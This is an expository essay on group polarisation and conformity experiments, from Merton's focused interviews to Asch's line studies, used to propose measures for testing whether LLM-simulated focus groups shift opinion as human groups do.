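# Group polarisation and conformity as a test of LLM-simulated focus groups

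## What discussion can do to the opinions in a focus group

A focus group is a moderated discussion, usually among four to ten people, that a researcher holds to learn what they think about a subject and how they talk about it. Market researchers rely heavily on the method, as do people who study health, politics and law. The members do not have to agree, but they hear one another, and people who discuss a question often change their opinions or say things in the group that they would not say alone. Social psychologists have measured such changes in laboratories since the 1950s.

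Researchers and companies now also run focus groups with no people in them. They instruct a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, to respond as a particular person or type of person. Several of these simulated participants then discuss a question. This costs very little, and no one has to recruit participants. The risk is that the discussion goes in a way that no human discussion would. For example, the simulated participants might all settle on one reasonable middle answer when real ones would have hardened their views, split, or kept an objection to themselves. A researcher who read the transcript would then draw a false conclusion about real groups.

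### Where the method came from

When the sociologist Robert Merton died in 2003, the New York Times called him the father of the focus group. His involvement began on 23 November 1941, when he came to supper with his colleague Paul Lazarsfeld, who directed the Office of Radio Research. The two men then went to a studio where listeners were hearing broadcasts, because a government department wanted to know whether its morale-building propaganda worked. Listeners pressed a green button when they liked something and a red one when they disliked it, and a machine plotted the responses as a curve. The curve didn't show the reasons for their reactions, so an interviewer then questioned the listeners as a group. Merton thought the interviewer was steering the answers and not asking enough about the specific moments people had reacted to. He passed Lazarsfeld notes saying so, and Lazarsfeld told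 him to interview the next group himself. Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, credits Lazarsfeld with the group format and Merton with the loose, open questioning, which he had learned from interviewing homeless people in Boston for a public works programme.

Calling Merton the father of the focus group is too generous. Tadajewski points out in *Focus Groups* that the sociologist Emory Bogardus described group interviews in 1926, and had noticed that people who had to defend an answer to someone else in the group came up with points they had not thought of before. Herta Herzog, who studied radio audiences, had been interviewing people singly and in groups since 1933, and Tadajewski gives her priority over Merton. Merton and his co-authors did not use the term "focus group". They wrote about the "focused interview", in which the focus was the film or broadcast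 that the participants had just seen or heard.

After Merton's book on the technique came out in 1956, social scientists mostly forgot the method for three decades, while Lazarsfeld's students and co-workers carried it into advertising. It returned to the social sciences in the mid-1980s, and by Morgan's count more than 5,000 articles referred to it in 2020 alone. In 1987 Merton complained that marketers treated the groups as findings in themselves. His own team had used them to get hypotheses and relied on surveys to establish how many people held a given view. His complaint also applies to simulated groups, because the average opinion of six participants, human or simulated, is a poor estimate of what a population thinks. The ratings below only trace what happens to opinions inside a group.

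### Why researchers want people to talk to each other

Focus groups can show things that separate interviews would miss, though interviews are a simpler way to collect opinions. In *Qualitative Research*, a guide for medical researchers, Kitzinger (1995) explains that group members question each other, swap anecdotes, tease and argue, and in doing so show how they reach their views and which views their circle takes for granted. She recommends groups of four to eight people and sessions of one to two hours, with a facilitator who sits back at first and later pushes the group to explore its disagreements.

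Interaction can also hide opinions. Kitzinger ran groups in a home for old people where some residents tried to stop others from criticising the staff, interrupting them with cries of "you can't complain". A transcript of such a session would contain less criticism than the residents felt. She recommends offering each member a short questionnaire or a private word with the researcher afterwards. This separates what members say in front of the group (public opinion) from what they report alone (private opinion). She also advises analysts to look for minority views and to distinguish opinions that people voiced in spite of the group from the group's consensus.

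### How a simulated group is assembled

Each simulated participant starts with a persona, a description of the person the model should play. It may include demographics, past survey answers or a life story. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) compared five levels of persona detail on 100 open-ended questions and seven models. The levels were no persona, a one-sentence occupation, a short list of basic demographics, a profile of about 60 words that added details such as income, religion and politics, and a biography of about 150 words. On most of the models, the one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain in variety of opinion, and on some of them, adding basic demographics reduced that variety. A long, realistic persona is therefore weak evidence that the participants will disagree as real people do.

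The next component is a moderator, usually another copy of the model with its own instructions. In *Focus Agent*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first tried to generate a whole discussion from a single prompt, but both the content and the length fell well short. They then gave the moderator a role similar to a human moderator's. It divides the session into stages, each with a topic and a time allowance (a hundred words count as one minute), and summarises what participants have said at the end of each stage because models lose track of long conversations.

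A simulated discussion also needs a rule for choosing who speaks. In Focus Agent, the model scores how engaged each participant is with the conversation so far, and the highest scorer speaks next if their score passes a threshold. If no one passes it, the moderator asks a new question. The moderator also prompts any participant who has said almost nothing, or who has spoken only about a third as much as the most talkative member. Yao used a simpler scheme with five personas and three rounds. The personas answered independently in the first round and saw the full discussion before speaking in the later ones.

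Simulated participants influence each other only through the shared transcript. At each turn, the program sends the model one persona and the discussion so far, and asks for the next contribution. A single model commonly plays every participant, so unlike six strangers, they all share the same training and whatever default opinions came with it.

The wording of the task matters too, because agreement is not a finding if the builder told participants to reach it. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), a study that uses simulated groups to test social theories, has four participants discuss a question until they agree, because the human experiment it follows did the same. Yao deliberately asked for neither agreement nor dispute, which is closer to what happens in a focus group.

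The last step is to collect final ratings. Many simulated focus groups skip it and produce only discussion, so readers have to guess how far anyone's opinion moved. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of human discussions built for comparison with LLMs, provides the clearest model for this step. Each human participant privately rated a statement on a six-point scale from "certainly disagree" to "certainly agree" and gave a reason. Participants then wrote short public posts and chatted with each of the three other group members in turn over three rounds, before privately rating the statement again. The LLM simulating a participant receives that person's demographics, starting rating, reason and first post, and has to produce the rest, including the final private rating. The chats were one-to-one and had no moderator, so these were not focus groups, but the before-and-after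 design can be applied directly to them.

### Differences before the talk, changes during it

A simulated group can fail before or during the discussion, and the two failures look alike in the final transcript. The participants may differ too little from the start. This is called variance collapse when simulated respondents, asked separately, give a narrower range of answers than the people they represent. Or the participants may start with a human range of opinion but change in a way that people do not. The usual worry is over-convergence, in which the members of a simulated group end up closer in opinion than those of a matched human group.

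Yao's study is about the range of opinions at the start, which Yao treats as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful simulation. To study change on its own, a researcher can replay a real group's discussion, replacing each member with a model that has the same starting opinion. DEBATE allows this. Since the replayed group begins where the human group began, any difference at the end must have arisen during the discussion or in the final report.

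### Six people and four ways it could go

Suppose six people rate a proposal from -3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), with 0 as neutral. Before they talk, their private ratings are -1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 1.0, so the group leans mildly in favour. One measure of within-group spread, or how much the members differ, is the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly the typical distance from the mean. Here it is 1.29. Another measure is the share of members who hold a minority view, which here is one in six, the member at -1.

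In outcome A the same six people, in the same order, end at 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The mean has risen to 1.83 and the SD has fallen to 0.69, so the group has both polarised and converged. Group polarisation means that after discussion the members' average opinion lies further in the direction it already leaned. Convergence means that members' opinions have moved closer together, wherever the average goes. The word "polarisation" misleads many readers because in everyday use it suggests two hostile camps, but the group in outcome A is more united than when it started.

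In outcome B everyone ends at 1. The group has converged without polarising, and it has reached full consensus, which means that every member ends with the same answer. In outcome C the ratings are -2, -1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The mean is still 1.0, but the SD has grown to 1.91 and the group has split. This is polarisation in the everyday sense, but not group polarisation as defined above.

In outcome D, the care home example, everyone says 1 aloud but the private ratings stay where they were. This is public conformity. Conformity in general means changing an answer towards other people's answers because they gave them. Ratings make it hard to establish that this was the reason for a change. In outcome B, all six members could have given in to the group, or a good argument could have persuaded them.

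Some experiments also require the group to reach a joint decision. Choice shift is the difference between that decision and the average of the members' earlier individual choices. If the six had to agree on a number and chose 2, the choice shift would be +1.0, whatever each of them thought privately afterwards. Ordinary focus groups make no joint decision, so they have no choice shift.

### Four measures

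The group's mean rating is m₀ before discussion and m₁ after, and the standard deviation of its ratings is SD₀ before and SD₁ after. Four measures cover the outcomes above.

Mean shift = sign(m₀) × (m₁ − m₀)

Change in spread = SD₁ − SD₀, where SD = √( Σ(xᵢ − m)² ÷ n )

Full-consensus rate = groups in which every member ends on the same rating ÷ all groups

Minority survival = members who began on the minority side and ended there ÷ members who began there

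The sign in the mean shift is +1 if the group started above the neutral point and -1 if it started below, so a positive result always means the group moved in the direction of its initial lean. Ratings on a scale whose midpoint is not zero need the midpoint subtracted first. A group that starts at neutral has no lean and is excluded. In the formula for the SD, xᵢ is one member's rating and n is the number of members. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, which would turn the starting 1.29 into 1.41, so SDs from two studies are comparable only if both use the same version. The minority side is the side of neutral opposite to the group's lean, and groups with nobody on it do not count towards minority survival.

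| Outcome | Mean shift | Change in spread | Full consensus | Minority survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: polarisation with convergence | +0.83 | −0.60 | no | 0 of 1 |
| B: everyone ends at 1 | 0 | −1.29 | yes | 0 of 1 |
| C: split | 0 | +0.62 | no | 1 of 1 |
| D: what members say aloud | 0 | −1.29 | yes | 0 of 1 |
| D: what members report privately | 0 | 0 | no | 1 of 1 |

These numbers are invented, and real changes can be much smaller. In the human groups that Chuang and colleagues set aside for testing, the private SD fell by an average of only 0.10 on the six-point scale.

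Existing research uses versions of the mean and spread measures. *Deliberative Distortions*, a study of organised public discussions by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, distinguishes "homogenization" (the variance falls) from "polarization" (the mean moves closer to the nearer extreme). Chuang and colleagues compute the change in SD separately for public posts and private ratings, which is necessary to tell outcome B from outcome D.

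Minority survival is less common, but it is included because of an argument in *Group-Induced Extremization*. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude reviewed the human experiments and concluded that groups become more extreme mainly when they start with a majority on one side and a minority on the other. They proposed that the shift comes largely from the minority crossing over. Outcome A partly fits this explanation. The six ratings rise by five points in total, and two of those points come from the one opponent moving from -1 to 1. If that person had not moved, the mean would have reached 1.5 instead of 1.83. The simulated groups in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so they have no opponent to convert and cannot show polarisation happening this way.

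Readers also need to check how a study defines polarisation and conformity. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) measures polarisation as the average distance of opinions from the centre of the scale, ignoring direction. On that index the six people start at 1.33. Outcome A raises it to 1.83, and the split in outcome C raises it to 2.0, although the group's mean does not change in outcome C. The index is a reasonable measure of extremity, but it does not distinguish a group that becomes more extreme in one direction from one that splits towards both extremes. The same study counts a change of stance as conformity if it brings an agent closer to the majority, so its conformity score also includes persuasion.

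### Why matching the mean is not enough

Suppose a human group ends in outcome C and its simulated copy ends in outcome B. Two of the six humans oppose the proposal, one of them more strongly than before, while everyone in the simulated group mildly approves. A report that compares averages would still show a perfect match, because both groups have a mean of 1.0 and a mean shift of zero. The simulation would give the wrong answer to anyone who ran it to find out who would object and why.

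Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, reach a similar judgement about conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options that vary on several features at once. They reran published experiments with simulated respondents and argue that reproducing a figure, or getting the direction of most effects right, shows that the aggregate output is similar but does not justify replacing human respondents.

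Adding the spread helps, but the mean and SD together can still miss changes of opinion. If the member at -1 and the member at 3 swapped ratings, both figures would stay the same even though two people had reversed their views. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of deliberation, warns that opinions can reorganise in complex ways that standard polarisation metrics may miss. Minority survival catches the swap, since the original opponent has crossed over, but only if the researcher tracks which member gave which rating.

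The change in spread can also mislead when groups start with different spreads. For example, a simulated group that suffers from variance collapse might start at 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, with the same mean as the human group (1.0) and an SD of 0.58. If all six members then settle on 1, the SD falls by 0.58, almost as much as the human group's did in outcome A (0.60). But the simulated group started with little disagreement and ended with none, while the human group still ranged from 1 to 3.

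## Laboratory experiments on group polarisation

Research on group polarisation began with studies of risk. Stoner's 1961 MIT master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, compared the risks that people accept alone with those they accept as a group. Early studies used choice dilemmas. In one, an electrical engineer with a wife and child has a secure job on modest pay, and a small new company offers him more money and perhaps a share in the business. Participants tick the lowest chance of success, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, at which he should join the company, or advise him to refuse whatever the odds.

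Groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average before discussion. Psychologists called this choice shift the risky shift. The result surprised people because earlier work had suggested that groups moderate their members. In the early studies, the shift also appeared in the answers members gave alone after the discussion, even two to six weeks later.

The name "risky shift" soon looked too narrow, because some dilemmas made groups more cautious. Stoner (1967) studied shifts in both directions in his doctoral thesis, *The effect of general values on cautious and risky shifts*. Groups turned out to move towards risk on problems where people already favour risk, and towards caution where they already favour caution. Fraser, Gouge and Billig (1971) measured this on a scale from 1 (risky) to 7 (cautious). On items where the sample leaned towards risk, the average fell from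 2.42 to 1.67. On cautious items it rose only from 5.27 to 5.45, and Lamm and colleagues, who tabulated the early results, count polarisation on the risky items alone.

### From risk to politics

Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) showed that the effect also occurs in discussions that do not involve risk, and introduced the term group polarisation. Their participants were 140 male secondary school students, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The students rated statements about Charles de Gaulle, then the French president, or about Americans (for example, "American economic aid is always used for political pressure") on a scale from -3 to +3. Each student rated the statements alone, discussed them in a small group until everyone agreed on a rating, and then rated them alone again.

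The average opinion of De Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and the average opinion of Americans fell from -0.61 to -1.09. Under the convention that Lamm and colleagues use, the later figures are the positions the groups agreed on, so these changes are choice shifts. The experiment is important because the students kept their more extreme positions in the final private ratings, when they no longer had to agree with anyone. This is hard to explain if they had only been going along with the group in public.

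Myers and Bishop (1970) dropped the requirement to agree and used a questionnaire on racial attitudes to form more prejudiced and less prejudiced groups. Each group then discussed a different set of racial questions, rated from -9 to +9. The less prejudiced groups rose from 2.94 to 3.41, while the more prejudiced groups moved the other way and ended at -3.01, so discussion widened the gap. People who answered twice without discussion did not shift.

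Other experimenters soon found similar shifts. Doise (1969) used students' opinions of their own school, and Gouge and Fraser (1972) used social issues. The table gives results from the review by Lamm and colleagues. A shift is positive when the average moves away from neutral.

| Experiment | What people rated | Scale | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni | De Gaulle | -3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | +0.28 |
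| Moscovici and Zavalloni | Americans | -3 to +3 | -0.61 | -1.09 | +0.48 |
| Doise | their own school | -3 to +3 | -0.34 | -0.60 | +0.26 |
| Myers and Bishop, less prejudiced groups | racial issues | -9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | +0.47 |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig, risky items | advice in a dilemma | 1 to 7 | 2.42 | 1.67 | +0.75 |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig, cautious items | advice in a dilemma | 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 5.45 | +0.18 |
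| Gouge and Fraser, items most people agreed with | social issues | 1 to 11 | 3.26 | 2.47 | +0.79 |
| Gouge and Fraser, items most people disagreed with | social issues | 1 to 11 | 7.33 | 7.56 | +0.23 |

These shifts are about 2 to 13 per cent of the scale's length. Roger Brown, who spent fifty pages of his 1986 textbook on the subject, used the experiment as a class exercise for years and warned students beforehand that the effect is not large and does not occur in every group.

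### New arguments

Burnstein and Vinokur, who developed persuasive arguments theory in the 1970s, explained the shift by what group members learn from each other. Each member arrives knowing some of the arguments for and against a proposal, and their opinion reflects the balance of those arguments. Because the group leans one way, most of the arguments raised in discussion support that side, and the ones a member hasn't heard before move them further towards it.

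A small example shows what the theory predicts. Suppose an argument counts as +0.5 if it is for a proposal and −0.5 if it is against, and a person's rating is the sum of the values of the arguments they know. In three groups of four, each person starts out knowing two arguments for the proposal and one against, so all twelve rate it +0.5. The groups differ only in who knows which arguments. During the discussion, everyone shares every argument they know.

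| Group | What each member knows at the start | Arguments known afterwards | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | one shared argument for, one argument for that nobody else knows, one shared argument against | 5 for, 1 against | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Y | the same two arguments for and the same one against | 2 for, 1 against | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Z | two shared arguments for, one argument against that nobody else knows | 2 for, 4 against | +0.5 | -1.0 |

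So the theory predicts that starting ratings alone don't determine the shift. Group X becomes much more extreme although nobody in it disagreed, while group Z ends up on the opposite side. When one language model plays every participant, the participants may well resemble group Y, since they all draw on the same stock of arguments. A discussion could then polarise in this way only if the personas brought out different arguments, and not just different opinions.

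The human evidence fits the theory reasonably well. In a later experiment by Myers and Bishop (1971), 76 per cent of the arguments supported the side that most of the sample already favoured, and polarisation was stronger where that share was higher. Turner (2021), in *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization*, reports that Burnstein and Vinokur found insincere arguments had no influence. But he objects that the theory treats arguments as persuasive regardless of who makes them. It also assumes that only new arguments count, whereas Brauer (1995) found that repeating one's own view adds to the shift.

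In mathematical models of opinion, a group's average does not change if people only move towards one another's positions, with equal influence. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, describes an alternative called directional updating, in which a person moves in the direction a message supports, whatever their current opinion. Someone at +2 who hears a mild argument in favour can move to +2.5. Models with this rule can reproduce group polarisation.

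### Other people's positions

Social comparison theory explains polarisation without any exchange of arguments. People want others to think well of them, so they work out which side the group values, compare themselves with the others, and take a position at least as far towards that side as they do. Someone who sees themselves as a supporter of a popular cause may find that everyone else supports it just as much, and then support it a little more strongly.

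The distinctive prediction is that knowing the others' positions is enough to produce polarisation. Several experiments have found this, including studies of blackjack in which players placed riskier bets after merely seeing what other members of the group bet. Turner accepts these results but points out that the explanation doesn't make clear how people infer a norm more extreme than the average of the positions they have just seen.

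The two theories make the same prediction for a group that leans one way, but opposite predictions for a group divided into two equal camps. If people compare themselves mainly with their own side, the camps should move apart. If they respond to arguments, the camps should move together, because each hears the other's arguments for the first time. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* tested this in two experiments with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved strongly towards each other, and the usual polarisation of the group average was small by comparison. They moved less on popular discussion topics, as persuasive arguments theory predicts, because people have already heard most of the arguments on those topics.

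In a 1986 meta-analysis of results from both research traditions, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute to polarisation and that each can work without the other. Persuasive arguments tended to have larger effects. The meta-analysis settled much of the dispute between the two camps, but it compared only these two processes and so could not rule out others.

### Distance from the other side

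Self-categorisation theory, developed by the psychologist John Turner (not the Turner of the 2021 thesis) and his colleagues, holds that people think of themselves as members of a group and conform to the position that best represents it. The best representative is close to fellow members and far from outsiders, which the theorists measure by dividing a person's average distance from outsiders by their average distance from fellow members.

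Four people at 0, 1, 2 and 3 have an average position of 1.5. If the outsiders they have in mind are opponents at -2, the ratios are 1.0, 2.25, 3.0 and 2.5, so the person at 2 represents the group best and the group should move up towards 2. If the outsiders are enthusiasts at +5, the ratios are 2.5, 3.0, 2.25 and 1.0, and the same group should move down towards 1.

Self-categorisation theory gives people outside the discussion a more direct role than the other explanations here do. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990) predicted that a group would become more cautious when facing a risk-taking rival and riskier when facing a cautious one, and reported support for this. In another experiment, participants listened to recordings of people arguing. Those who expected to join the speakers' group shifted further in the direction they already leaned, while those who thought the speakers belonged to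 an opposing group tended to shift away from it. Persuasive arguments theory does not obviously explain this difference. The evidence that people calculate anything like self-categorisation theory's meta-contrast ratio is much weaker, and Turner (2021) doubts that anyone could test it.

### Unequal influence

In *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* (1999), Friedkin argues that shifts arise because some members have more influence than others. In the simplest version of his approach, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's opinions. If the four people at 0, 1, 2 and 3 have equal weight, the group settles on 1.5. If the person at 3 has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the group settles on 1.8. If the person at 0 has the extra weight instead, it settles on 1.2.

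Unequal influence alone therefore produces shifts in both directions. It produces group polarisation only if the more extreme members tend to have more influence, perhaps because they are more confident. Doise's participants did rate the extreme member of their group as more influential and more certain than chance would predict. Lamm and colleagues suggest that the participants may have worked backwards, noticing that the group had become more extreme and crediting the person who had yielded least.

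Under this explanation, a group's final opinion is a weighted average of its members' opinions, so it cannot fall outside their range. Under persuasive arguments theory, a group of four people at +0.5 can end at +2.0. Mock juries have settled on damages higher or lower than any member wanted beforehand, so unequal influence cannot fully explain the shifts. Friedkin's own experiments give the explanation only modest support, and Turner notes that several of the estimated shifts have confidence intervals that include zero.

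Another account also has the group converge on its majority, but explains differently who forms that majority. Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, had groups of three discuss online how much to bet on whether the favourite in an American football game would win by more than the bookmakers' margin. Members argue about how likely a team is to win, and equal differences in their bets don't reflect equal differences in that estimate. Under the formula that Gabbay and colleagues use, bets of 2, 6 and 10 dollars correspond to beliefs of roughly 63, 78 and 85 per cent. In conversation, the two larger bettors therefore sound much closer to each other than to the smallest. They form a majority at around 8 dollars and the third person comes round to it, so the group ends up above its initial average of 6 dollars.

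The experiment produced a significant shift towards riskier bets on only one side of the wager. The shifts were larger when members began further apart, and when all three could talk to each other rather than communicate in a chain. Gabbay and colleagues explain the one-sidedness by arguing that fans tend to discuss who will win the game, not whether the favourite will beat the margin. Someone making a small bet against the favourite may still expect it to win, so members of those groups don't all sound as if they are on the same side. Standard theories predict polarisation in any group whose members lean the same way, but half of such groups in this experiment did not polarise.

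### Pooled evidence

*Information Aggregation and Group Decisions* (Sobel, 2006) shows that polarisation need not be a defect in how groups reason, although much of the literature treats it as one. Suppose four people start from even odds that a proposal will work, and each has an independent piece of evidence that alone raises the probability of success to 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. When they combine their evidence, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5 to 1. The group should then be 84 per cent confident, although no member was above 60 per cent.

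If all four had relied on the same newspaper article, they would have had only one piece of evidence between them and should have stayed at 60. If two had been at 60 and two at 40, they should have ended at 50. The rational account therefore predicts polarisation only when people's evidence is independent and points the same way. Persuasive arguments theory makes similar predictions. On both accounts, people should ignore an argument they have already counted, so neither easily explains Brauer's finding about repetition.

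Sobel goes further and proves that, without knowing how people's information is related, almost any set of individual recommendations is compatible with almost any rational group decision. So an experimenter who sees only ratings before and after discussion can't tell whether the group made a mistake. Sobel (2014) applies the same reasoning to juries that award punitive damages. He also describes cases where groups should be moderate. His argument concerns what we can infer from polarisation, and doesn't show that real groups pool evidence well.

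### Spread, and groups that do not polarise

Opinions usually get closer together during these experiments. The students in Moscovici and Zavalloni's study used fewer points of the scale after discussion, although Lamm and colleagues point out that having to agree might be enough to cause that.

Convergence can raise a group's average while making its members less extreme. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and -2 on a scale from -5 to +5. The member at -2 moves to 0, through either persuasion or group pressure of the kind that Solomon Asch studied in the 1950s, and the others stay where they are. The group's average rises from 1.5 to 2.0, which counts as polarisation, and the standard deviation falls from 2.5 to 1.9. But the members' average distance from neutral also falls, from 2.5 to 2.0, because the member who moved is now neutral. Two early studies found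 that group averages became more extreme while individual positions didn't. Myers and Bishop (1971) found that individuals became more extreme as well, but they had selected items on which the sample leaned clearly to one side.

There is little reason to expect polarisation in groups whose members do not lean the same way. The balanced undergraduate groups moved towards the middle, and Luskin and colleagues found no routine polarisation in organised public discussions, whose groups are usually mixed. Familiarity also seems to matter, as established groups and groups discussing problems they know well polarise less.

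Groups still polarise when they communicate only by text, as simulated participants do. Sia and colleagues (2002) found that people discussing questions online polarised more when they could not see or identify one another. Taylor and MacDonald (2002) found less polarisation than expected in a more realistic online setting.

### How secure the effect is

Chicago Booth's *Polarization* reports that hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries have found group polarisation. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven experiments, mostly West German, on risk, probability estimates and negotiating positions. Turner argues that most of the studies share a flaw, in which case their large number adds little support.

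His objection concerns the ends of the scale. Suppose four people hold views whose real strength is 0, 1, 2 and 5, with an average of 2. The scale stops at 3, so they report 0, 1, 2 and 3, which average 1.5. They then talk, converge on their true average, and all report 2. The researcher sees a rise of half a point, although the group has only converged. This happens because the scale records the strongest supporter's move from 5 to 2 as a move from 3 to 2.

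Turner modelled this process statistically and searched for cases in which convergence alone would produce the published numbers. For De Gaulle, he could reproduce the reported rise with a true average that stayed at 1.2 and a spread that narrowed after discussion. He concludes that over 90 per cent of the published detections he examined are plausibly false. He also criticises the usual statistical tests, which treat ratings as continuous and often ignore that members of a group influence each other.

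Calling a result "plausibly false" doesn't show that it is false. Turner looked for the hidden opinions that would best explain a result away, but participants may not have held them. The further a group's average lies from the end of the scale, the more extreme those hidden opinions have to be. Convergence also can't explain why the same recorded arguments moved people in different directions depending on who they thought was speaking. It doesn't apply in the same way to bets, which have no seven-point limit, although Gabbay and colleagues found that bets shifted on only one side.

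Discussion does seem to make some like-minded groups more extreme, though the direction of the shift is better established than its size. The averages in the table probably overstate how far opinions moved, at least for groups that began near the end of a scale. The evidence falls well short of establishing polarisation as a law of group discussion.

### What a simulation would have to reproduce

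With the same model, instructions and moderator, groups that start out leaning in favour should become more favourable, and groups that start out leaning against should become more opposed. Testing only favourable groups would be a mistake, because a model that tends to agree with whatever people propose would pass. Balanced groups are a useful check, since their members should move towards each other while the average changes little. A model that polarises those groups too is biased towards extremes and isn't responding to the discussion as people do.

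The shift should also vary by item. French students' attitudes moved nearly twice as far on Americans as on De Gaulle, and Fraser, Gouge and Billig found a shift four times as large on risky items as on cautious ones. A simulation that shifts opinion by the same amount on every topic hasn't captured this, even if its average shift matches the human average. Ideally, the size of the shift would depend on how many unshared arguments the members bring, which a researcher can control by giving each simulated participant different facts.

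Finally, members should still hold their new positions when they answer alone, so a simulation needs private ratings before and after the discussion, even if the group also agrees on a joint answer. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* tried to recreate these experiments and found an average shift of -0.09 points, slightly towards neutral, compared with +0.28 and +0.48 for the French students. Turner's objection also applies to simulated ratings on a short scale, so a wider scale is safer, and the analysis should allow for differences between groups and between items.

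## Laboratory experiments on conformity

In most polarisation experiments, the members of a group already leaned the same way, whereas conformity experiments study a person who disagrees with everybody else. In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested a very simple version of this situation, with an obvious right answer and no discussion.

### One person against a group

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the main experiment. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and took turns calling out which of three vertical lines on one card matched the length of a single vertical line on another. All but one were confederates working with the experimenter. The real participant sat second to last, so he heard almost everyone else's answer before giving his own. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates all chose the same wrong line, which was off by between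 0.75 and 1.75 inches. They did not argue with the participant or show surprise at his answers.

Asch also had 37 other students write down their answers with no majority to contradict them, and they got 0.7 per cent of the same 12 comparisons wrong. The 123 students who faced a majority got 36.8 per cent wrong, so nearly all of their errors were due to the majority.

Many accounts present the experiment as proof that people give in easily, but the magazine The Psychologist points out that 63.2 per cent of the answers went against the majority. Neither this figure nor the overall error rate describes a typical participant, because people differed so much. The last column of the table shows roughly what would have happened if all 123 participants had been equally likely to give in on every round, with the same overall error rate.

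| Times a participant gave in, out of 12 | Asch's participants | If everyone had the same 37 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 29 | 1 |
| 1 to 7 | 59 | 118 |
| 8 to 12 | 35 | 4 |

In Asch's experiment, about a quarter of people never yielded, slightly more than a quarter yielded most of the time, and six yielded all 12 times. Individuals were also consistent across the session. Those who made no errors in the first half averaged 0.33 errors in the second, while those who yielded on all six early rounds averaged 5.7. A simulated group in which every participant yields about a third of the time would match Asch's overall rate but misrepresent almost every individual. The human benchmark is therefore the distribution of yielding across people.

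Participants sometimes gave in only partway. On some rounds the majority chose the worst line, and another wrong line lay between that one and the right one. More than a quarter of the errors on those rounds were for the line in between. On an opinion scale, this would look like someone moving from -1 to 0 when the rest of the group is at 2.

Asch interviewed every subject after the experiment. Some of those who stayed independent trusted their own eyesight. Others had come to believe that the majority was right but thought they should report what they saw. Among those who yielded, some quickly decided that they were wrong, and some didn't want to spoil the results. Many suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. All who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, so asking people afterwards whether the group influenced them is a poor way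 to measure conformity.

### Allies and numbers

In a 1955 article for *Scientific American*, Asch reported that participants made only a quarter as many errors when one partner broke the majority's unanimity by giving correct answers. Participants felt warmly towards the partner but denied that he was the reason for their independence. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when the dissenting confederate was wrong and chose a worse line than the majority did.

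When the partner joined the majority after six rounds, participants' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner left the room for an appointment with the dean.

Asch also varied the size of the majority. A single opponent had little effect. Two produced errors 13.6 per cent of the time and three produced 31.8 per cent, after which adding more people made little difference. Later theorists doubted that the effect levels off so early. Bibb Latané's social impact theory holds that influence depends on the strength, closeness and number of the people exerting it, and that each additional person adds less than the one before. One version makes impact proportional to the size of the majority raised to the power 0.46. A rival formula, the social influence model, produces an S-shaped curve that is almost flat beyond three:

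Influence = exp(−4 × exp(−N^1.75)), where N is the size of the majority.

The next table sets the influence of three people at 1.00 in each case.

| Size of majority | Asch's errors | Social impact theory | Social influence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | very few | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | little change | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 8 | little change | 1.57 | 1.00 |

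Neither formula reproduces Asch's jump in conformity between majorities of two and three. In *Culture and Conformity*, a meta-analysis of line-judgement experiments, Bond and Smith (1996) fitted both formulas and a straight line to the American studies and found no significant difference in fit. Larger majorities produced more conformity overall, but the shape of the curve remains unsettled. In *Social Influence and Group Identity*, Spears (2021) makes the more basic objection that theories of this kind leave unclear what makes one source of influence stronger than another.

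### Wanting approval and wanting to be right

Asch's participants could have conformed for two different reasons. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes normative influence, which is pressure to meet other people's expectations, from informational influence, which is accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Someone who privately disagrees but conforms to avoid ridicule is responding to normative influence, while someone who conforms because seven people seem unlikely to misjudge the same line is responding to informational influence.

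The distinction implies that people who go along only for approval should return to their own view when they answer in private, while people whom the others have convinced should keep their new one.

Deutsch and Gerard tested this with 101 students at New York University. Some sat with three confederates and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights on a panel showed what three other people had supposedly chosen. Each student judged two series of lines, and in one the lines disappeared before anyone answered. The majority was wrong on a total of 24 rounds. The table shows the average number of errors in the majority's direction for groups of 11 to 15 students.

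| Situation | Errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face, answering aloud | 7.08 |
| Anonymous, answering by button | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, after noting their own answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Face to face, after writing their own answer on paper | 1.67 |

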